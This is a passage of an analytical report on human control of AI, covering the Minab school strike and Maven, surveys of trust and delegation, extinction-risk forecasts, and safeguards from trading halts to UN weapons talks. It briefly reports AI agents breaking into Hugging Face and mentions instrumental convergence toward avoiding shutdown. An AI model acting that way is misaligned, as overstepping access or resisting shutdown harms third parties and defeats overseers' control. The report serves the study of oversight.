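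Reuters reported on 5 March that American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Six days later, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cited two sources who said the officials preparing the target files appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. Reuters could not establish how the old data got into the files, or whether anything else had contributed to the error. The New York Times reported the same day that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

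### What the software did in Minab

AI did not create the false record, which was years older than the software's use in this war. The headline of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states the view of its sources. The article added that reviewers who did not compare new satellite images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the site was military.

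In Bloomberg's later account, software played a larger part. People entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day of strikes. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they thought it would. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the records had been checked. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) points out that Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack.

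However, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if they concern different software, or if the alerts showed only that a record was old, not that the building had become a school. If officers bypassed a warning, they are at fault, but if they wrongly believed that Maven was checking the records, more of the fault lies with whoever trained them.

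Accounts also differ on Claude's role in the campaign. The Decoder reports that Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude selected the school.

Speed probably contributed. The armed forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra checks. The haste came from the plan for an overwhelming first day, since the site was a fixed target that had been in American databases for years. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the launch. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026)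 that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of checking a target, and called the strike a failure of basic doctrine.

People have made the same kind of mistake without AI, even when planning strikes at a much slower pace. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had misidentified the building and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Still, slower, more manual planning might have caught the error in Minab, because officers with fewer targets to prepare might have looked at a recent photograph.

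### Who has answered for Minab

After Belgrade, President Bill Clinton apologised, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damage. Within a year, the CIA had dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Nothing comparable seems to have happened in the nine months since Minab. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and no one is publicly known to have lost their job or faced charges.

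A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a lack of information does not explain the delay. President Trump nevertheless said in March that Iran had hit the school. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he would not say that the United States was responsible and described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base.

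An outside investigation delivered its findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. That is plausible given how long the record had been wrong, but Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. The report does not seem to have been released by early December.

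A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Torpey reports that the mission found US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, acted recklessly, and failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target. If the mission is right, there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because people could have foreseen and prevented the harm. But the mission cannot punish anyone, and the victims' families could hardly sue in American courts, because the law that lets people sue the US government excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country.

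Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some. The changes may well prevent another strike based on an old record. They also give officers more reason to expect the software to do the checking, so someone would need to find out how many bad records it still misses.

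Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. No court has examined that claim, but another developer's liability is now before a court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case could test whether a developer must answer for particular actions of its AI agents that it did not plan. Matthias thought that nobody could answer for a machine's actions in a similar situation.

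## Surveys and forecasts

Some staff at Central Command wrongly believed that Maven would flag stale records, and this became public only after the strike on Minab. Surveys can uncover such beliefs before an accident by asking people how well they understand their AI systems, what they let the systems do, and whether they could manage without them. The answers depend partly on who is asking. A bank has reason to sound careful when its regulator asks, and a company that sells AI benefits when customers say they can't do without it.

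### What financial firms tell British regulators

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms and found that only 2 percent of their AI uses were fully autonomous. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46 percent said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, and 34 percent said they understood it completely. Firms understood outside suppliers' models less well than their own.

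Among the firms using AI, 84 percent had made at least one person responsible for their overall approach to it. But responsibility for particular uses was usually split between three or more people or bodies, such as executives, data scientists and the business units using the system. If something went wrong, a firm that divided responsibility this way could face the same problem of many hands that followed the Patriot shootdowns.

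The regulators published the latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. The survey received 196 responses, but only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire. The 2026 figures below are as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
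| Share of the most important AI systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Top three suppliers' share of cloud computing | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warn against comparing the results closely, because different firms responded and the questions changed. Still, the third row shows the largest change and matters most for dependence. Outside suppliers now provide more than half of the systems that firms themselves rated highest in importance.

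Four-fifths of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, and all of these used them to support human decisions. Of all respondents, 46 percent had agents that could act within fixed rules, 22 percent had agents that needed approval only for certain actions, and 2 percent, or about two firms out of 105, had agents with broad autonomy. The 2024 figure for broad autonomy was also 2 percent, but it was a share of AI uses rather than of firms, so the two figures cannot be used to tell whether autonomy has grown.

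Firms also seem in no hurry to delegate their riskiest decisions. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

The survey is less reassuring about whether firms would notice a fault. DIGIT reports that 94 percent of the firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent said they deeply understood the systems they bought from others, and that 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. These admissions are probably more reliable than the claims of caution, since a firm gains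 nothing by telling its regulator that it does not monitor its AI.

Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, gives a lower figure for agents, with around 21 percent of financial firms having moved beyond pilot projects. British firms may be ahead, but "deployed" can also mean anything from a coding assistant used by one team to software that handles customers. Firms with little AI to describe may also have been less willing to fill in the long British questionnaire.

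### What officers trust

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, ran some of the first experiments on how far American officers trust AI. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The armed forces choose many of their future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. They were a convenience sample, so they do not represent the armed forces as a whole.

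*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used by the US Army in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its accuracy, how many civilians died, and who regulated it. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the officers' trust.

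On the original five-point scale, fully autonomous systems scored an average of about 3.4, and systems that shared control with a person scored about 3.7. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and both scores are above the neutral midpoint of 3. Moving from the lowest number of civilian deaths to the highest reduced officers' trust by about 1.2 points, more than three times the effect of full autonomy.

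International regulation raised officers' trust by as much as full autonomy lowered it, and American regulation raised it almost as much. This supports the Pentagon's earlier view that responsible use would speed up adoption. But the officers were rating hypothetical systems, and some who welcomed regulation in a survey might resent it if it delayed a strike.

Trust in the technology did not clearly depend on whether China, Russia or an ally also used it. The theory that competition pushes armies to hand over decisions could still be right, because a commander may deploy a system she distrusts if she fears losing without it. A second experiment by Lushenko suggests that some officers would make that choice.

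*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that experiment, which asked officers at the same colleges about both trust and support. Lushenko randomly assigned them to read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Compared with this group, trust in AI that made strategic decisions was 18.8 percent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 percent lower under human oversight.

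Officers gave the most support to AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, but they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that goes against their preferences. If he is right, officers' doubts may do little to slow the spread of autonomous weapons.

Younger people may be less cautious about AI. In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the first experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that contributed a lot to the mission. Yet in the aircraft experiment, West Point cadets were less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice. These findings could both be true, since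 the first compares cadets with older officers and the second with civilians of a similar age. Cadets might also express trust in AI in general and still reject a bad recommendation.

All of Lushenko's data come from late 2023, before most of Maven's current users had accounts. Officers who now use such software every day may trust it more, or may have learned where it fails.

### Could companies go back?

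Most surveys that ask managers about working without AI come from companies that sell AI or related software. PagerDuty, which sells tools for handling computer outages, surveyed 1,500 executives. According to APMdigest's *75% of Companies Consider AI Essential to Operations*, 74 percent said their company would struggle to function without AI. PagerDuty reports that 81 percent said they would trust AI agents to act on the company's behalf in a crisis.

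"Struggle to function" could mean a slow week or bankruptcy. An executive's answer also depends on what they count as AI. A bank that lost its fraud detection software, which may be many years old, would struggle far more than one that lost its chatbot.

Rallies' *IBM reveals 71% of firms can't switch AI vendors* describes an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, 71 percent of whom found it difficult to switch their main AI supplier. The headline overstates this, since firms that find switching difficult may still be able to do it. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude in about seven months. The executives also reported an average of six AI disruptions in the previous two years, which their companies evidently survived. More worryingly, 91 percent said they could not see clearly how their AI suppliers, models and infrastructure depended on one another. A company in that position could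 hardly know whether its backup would fail along with its main system.

In a survey by the workplace software company Slingshot, nearly half of Gen Z employees considered working without AI "no longer an option" (summarised in The Agile Brand Guide's *AI Is Now First Instinct for 51% of Employees*, 2026). Some may have lost the ability to work without it, or never had it, while others may have employers who require them to use it, as Shopify and Coinbase do.

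*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey by economists, suggests that these claims are exaggerated. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, the executives used it an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

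PagerDuty's finding that three-quarters of companies would struggle without AI is hard to reconcile with the economists' finding that AI has made no difference to productivity at nine in ten. The gap probably arises because PagerDuty surveyed companies that use AI unusually heavily and asked a question that was easy to agree with. A firm can also come to depend on a tool without gaining from it, for example by rebuilding its procedures around the tool at great expense, but this explanation is less likely. The economists' survey is the better guide to ordinary firms, though it began before some of the fastest growth in the use of agents.

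Survey wording also affects how much executives appear to delegate. In a Harris Poll of 900 chief executives for the AI software company Dataiku, 34 percent said they would not allow AI to make decisions without human approval (*Global AI Confessions Report*, 2026). Tech Observer's *CEOs fear AI failures could cost jobs* describes the other 66 percent as allowing AI to make business decisions autonomously. A chief executive whose software only reorders office supplies could truthfully be among that 66 percent, so the group is probably more comparable to the 46 percent of British financial firms whose agents act within fixed rules than to the 2 percent with broadly autonomous agents.

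### Saying and doing

Even people who honestly say they trust an AI may not delegate to it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded participants' trust and their choices in 392 trials. Participants chose to check the AI's work in 59 percent of trials, rejected its help in 29 percent and delegated fully in 12 percent. Those who trusted the AI more tended to delegate more, but in 79 percent of the trials where participants reported high trust, they chose to check its work or do without it. An executive who says she trusts AI agents in a crisis may therefore still want to approve their actions.

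People who choose to check an AI's actions may also check them badly. Most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through, yet all of them could have truthfully said in a survey that a person approved every action. Official rules can be just as poor a guide to practice, as the officers' accounts of Lavender suggest.

People can also misjudge their own work with AI just after doing it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks. Afterwards the 16 programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer when they could use it. The tools have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to doubt managers'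 estimates of how well a whole company checks its AI.

A better survey would ask reviewers what share of recommendations they check, and researchers would then compare the answers with the software's records. If reviewers said they opened the file in 90 percent of cases and the records showed 40 percent, the institution would learn that its managers were relying on an overestimate of how often recommendations were checked. None of the surveys of firms and officers described here included this comparison.

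### Forecasts

Forecasts of how many decisions people will delegate are rare and vague. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that AI agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, up from none in 2024. Gartner gave no range, and the percentage means little without a definition of a decision. At an insurer that makes 100 decisions a day, the 15 made by software could be choices of font for letters or refusals of claims. In the same announcement, *Gartner Predicts Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Be Canceled by End of 2027*, the firm attributed the expected cancellations to cost, unclear benefits or poor risk controls.

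Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have modest effects over the next three years, raising productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent and reducing employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Neither group expects the economy to stop needing people soon, though executives have little experience predicting a technology that changes this fast.

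AI researchers have given much more alarming answers to questions about the long run. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of these researchers, collected answers from 2,778 of them in late 2023. One question asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 percent, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 19 percent.

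Another group of respondents answered a broader question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind. Their median was 5 percent, even though the broader outcome includes the narrower one and so cannot be less likely. Mentioning a failure of control apparently made disaster easier to imagine, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers give no separate probability for a gradual loss of control that leaves everyone alive.

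A smaller survey helps explain the spread. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may never have studied them because they found the premise implausible.

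In the United States, 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast and 8 percent think it is developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

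## Safeguards that have been tried

Institutions can take precautions without knowing which of these forecasts is right, and some started doing so decades ago. A safeguard matters here if it preserves control, accountability or the ability to withdraw a system. Every safeguard takes time or money, and an institution under pressure will be tempted to drop one that takes a lot of either and has no visible benefit.

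### Trading halts and kill switches

Stock exchanges have long interrupted automated trading. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, stop it again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. After the flash crash, regulators added a rule that pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. These pauses give people time to find out whether a price reflects news or a fault.

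But the prospect of a halt can also make investors sell sooner. Suppose the market is down 6 percent and a fund must raise cash today. If it waits and the decline reaches 7 percent, it won't be able to sell for 15 minutes and may then get a worse price. So it sells now, which pushes the market closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's stock market seems to have suffered from this effect in January 2016, when regulators introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5 percent fall and an early close at 7 percent. On two of the first four trading days, the market reopened after the halt and fell to 7 percent within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule after the second early close. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and co-authors, 2024) finds the same effect in a mathematical model, where prices swing more as the market approaches the threshold.

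Halting trading in a single company's shares does not clearly calm their price either. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared trading after halts with trading after similar price moves that had not led to a halt. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher than in the comparison cases, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. The halted shares may have had bigger news, which would explain part of the difference.

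Market-wide halts stopped US stock trading four times in March 2020, and the market did not fall as far as 13 percent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had probably calmed the market. However, its members had helped run the system they were judging, and they had no similar market without halts to compare it with.

Trading halts are therefore easier to justify as a way to give people time than as a way to calm prices. They cause problems even when they work. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

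A kill switch halts one firm's trading instead of the whole market's. Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. Knight Capital had no procedure for doing this. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, though, and stopping halfway may leave a firm holding shares it had planned to sell a second later.

A trading error at Citigroup in London shows that automatic limits can help when a person dismisses a warning. On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up alert without having to read all the warnings in it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (2024) found that automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to a selling program. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled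 the rest.

Cancelling the order stopped more than 99 percent of the sales that had got past the limits, largely because the program was designed to spread its sales over the day. A faster program would have left less time to notice the error. Regulators held Citigroup responsible and fined it £61.6 million.

### Exit plans for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, deals more directly with dependence. A bank that uses an outside technology supplier for an important function must have a documented and tested plan for leaving that supplier. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move its data and work without interrupting service. The contract must require the supplier to keep working during a transition period.

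DORA also lets European regulators inspect suppliers that many financial firms rely on. The regulators named the first 19 of these suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a supplier refuses to provide information, regulators can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They can only recommend changes to how the supplier works, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using it.

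No bank seems to have publicly reported leaving a major AI supplier under one of these plans, so the plans' effect is unknown. A plan can look adequate and still fail because the replacement model needs different instructions or gives different answers. Banks also pay for contract changes, spare capacity and tests that bring in no revenue.

### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, override their output and stop them. Another article requires institutions that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, personal credit and public benefits. The Act might not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, because it largely excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. It also excludes military AI.

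Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws of this kind assign people a task they cannot do. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but the physicians in Pakistan still followed many of the AI's errors after being trained to judge its output critically. An overseer who has a legal duty but no practical way to fulfill it may simply take the blame for the system's errors.

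Defenders of the Act can reply that it also puts duties on developers and employers, who control the screen design and the workload. This is a good answer if regulators check whether overseers catch errors, but the Act sets no minimum catch rate. Green's proposal, not yet adopted, would address his objection by requiring a government agency to show that its staff can oversee an algorithm before the agency uses it.

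The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off on the score.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for a user of a high-risk system. At €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours, enough to review 625 to 1,000 cases if a proper check takes 12 minutes. An office that decides 50,000 cases a year would have to spend far more or leave nearly all of them unchecked.

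### What human control of a weapon would require

Diplomats have discussed "meaningful human control" of weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on what it means. In UN talks in 2025, Pakistan drew a useful distinction between judgement and control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack.

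The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from those talks by the GGE on LAWS, turned this into practical limits. Commanders would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, and it would need either a way for people to deactivate it or a way to deactivate itself. A timer would meet the last requirement even where jamming had cut the radio link, as often happens in Ukraine.

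The limits work by restricting how much harm one mistake can do. If a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours, and meets r objects per square kilometre per hour that it would mistake for a target, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

r × A × T

If r is 0.02 wrongful attacks per square kilometre per hour (an invented figure), searching 10 square kilometres for one hour leads to 0.2 wrongful attacks on average. Searching 100 square kilometres for five hours leads to 10, but a limit of three attacks in total would keep the number to three or fewer. A commander who sets tight limits needs better information about where the enemy is, may lose a target that drives out of the area, and has to buy more weapons to cover the same ground.

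The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to go further. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This limit would exclude targets such as a bus carrying soldiers, which may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

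### The UN talks in 2026

The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. The report requires "control and human judgement", but it omits many of the practical limits in the June draft. Oh Se-jin's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean magazine *Hankyoreh 21*, compares the two versions. The group removed the limit on the number of attacks, the rule against a weapon changing its own mission without human approval, and the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It also removed the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

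IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out key safeguards, including human review of targets selected by AI. According to InternetUA's *РФ і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, the two countries' delegations brought about ten lawyers each and made many of the changes in some 15 hours of closed talks, too fast for smaller delegations to follow.

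Some objections were legal. Israel argued that the laws of war require a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, and do not make it illegal to use a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee exactly. The United States said that the deleted ban duplicated another paragraph. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the text without objection and only restated existing duties.

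Russia, India and Israel also called terms such as "traceability" unclear, and Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that people can reconstruct them. This is a modest requirement, and without such records investigators would struggle to establish who was responsible for a wrongful attack.

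Even the remaining wording commits states to little. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a set of meeting transcripts, records Turkey as saying that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control, and Russia as saying that states should choose their own forms of control. Some delegations had preferred "human judgement and control", because the reverse order could suggest that a machine may do the controlling.

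By contrast, the report's definition of an autonomous weapon is broad, covering any combination of weapons and components that can find, choose and kill a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that, read literally, this could include sensors and analytical software in a network merely because they might contribute to such an attack. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of them as parts of a weapon. According to the article, the negotiators probably did not settle whether they meant this.

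In November, governments met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Most supported negotiating a binding treaty by 2028, while Russia and the United States maintain that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the final text says states will "elaborate" an instrument. The text also drops the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. All decisions need consensus, so any country can block them.

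Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted the weapons for their own defence. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably face the same pressure.

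### People in charge of nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

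Russia does not seem to have made a matching pledge. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that its designers considered full automation but left the last step to officers in a bunker.

Critics object that nobody can verify these pledges, because software in a launch system is as hard to inspect as software in any other weapon. Inspections are also unlikely soon, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

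One reply is that leaders have little reason to cheat, because automation would take such an important decision out of their hands. This argument is persuasive for a state whose forces could survive a first strike. It is weaker for a state that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first minutes of an attack, because requiring a human decision could prevent it from retaliating at all.

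Arms control without inspections has a mixed record. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without formal inspections, and thousands of warheads left service. But the Soviet Union also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, states could explain their launch procedures to each other. This could not prove compliance, but it might make a misunderstanding less likely.

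A government can also keep a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons while software shapes the decision. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An officer whose warning system had been right for years might have trusted it. The American pledge covers actions that inform the decision, which is an advantage over the shorter statement by Biden and Xi. The pledge costs little money, but checking a warning takes time, and a president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

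### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement that covers more than weapons. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

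So far this is only a proposal. Disclosure and independent checks would help with accountability if companies and governments had to comply, but the G20 includes the United States and Russia, which resisted binding rules in Geneva. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Companies in Britain may therefore face no new duties while the talks continue.

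### Staying able to work without the system

Institutions can reduce their dependence on AI without waiting for a treaty. The most familiar method is to use several suppliers, and the Pentagon's replacement of Claude shows that this can work when rivals sell similar models. It works less well when the suppliers share a weakness. Suppose an office works 2,000 hours a year, and each of two suppliers is independently out of service for 1 percent of that time. The office would lose 20 hours a year if it relied on one supplier, but only about 12 minutes if it could switch between them. If both suppliers also rely on a network company that fails 0.2 percent of the time, the loss rises to a little over four hours. Using two suppliers also means the office has to pay for a second contract and test every procedure on both models.

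Keeping trained staff protects against the loss of all AI, but it is expensive. The benefits agency in the earlier example would have to pay $25 million to switch off its faulty software. If it had kept 100 of its 200 caseworkers and an up-to-date manual procedure, it would have to pay only $10 million: $6 million to hire 100 people and $4 million to work through a smaller backlog. Managers would then switch the software off if the yearly chance of serious harm exceeded 20 percent, instead of 50 percent. But 100 caseworkers cost $6 million a year, more than the $5 million in expected harm from the fault, so a manager who considered only that fault would dismiss them.

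Staff also need practice, and most of the evidence on this comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots were rusty but could still control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 pilots for *Flying the Needles* (2016) and found that recent practice mattered more for manual flying than long experience.

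These results suggest that an office's staff should practise making the judgements its software normally makes, as well as checking that someone can find the paper forms. The image-sorting office described earlier handles 3,000 images a day with AI and 600 without it. If it worked without AI on one of its 21 working days a month, it would sort 2,400 fewer images, or about 4 percent of its monthly total, but its managers would learn how much their analysts could still do. For most offices that use frontier models, such rehearsals have only been proposed, and no published trial seems to show how often staff would need them.

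Staged deployment limits the damage from a new system by giving it to a few users first. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers before the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. If the company had first sent it to 1 percent of those computers and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards.

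Rolling out a system in stages causes delay, which can be dangerous when an update protects against an attack. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models leaves little time for stages, although Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the testing requirements in Trump's June memorandum as a move towards caution. Short stages also reveal only sudden faults. To detect a slow loss of skill, an institution would have to keep part of its work on the old system for months or years while competitors switched everything over.
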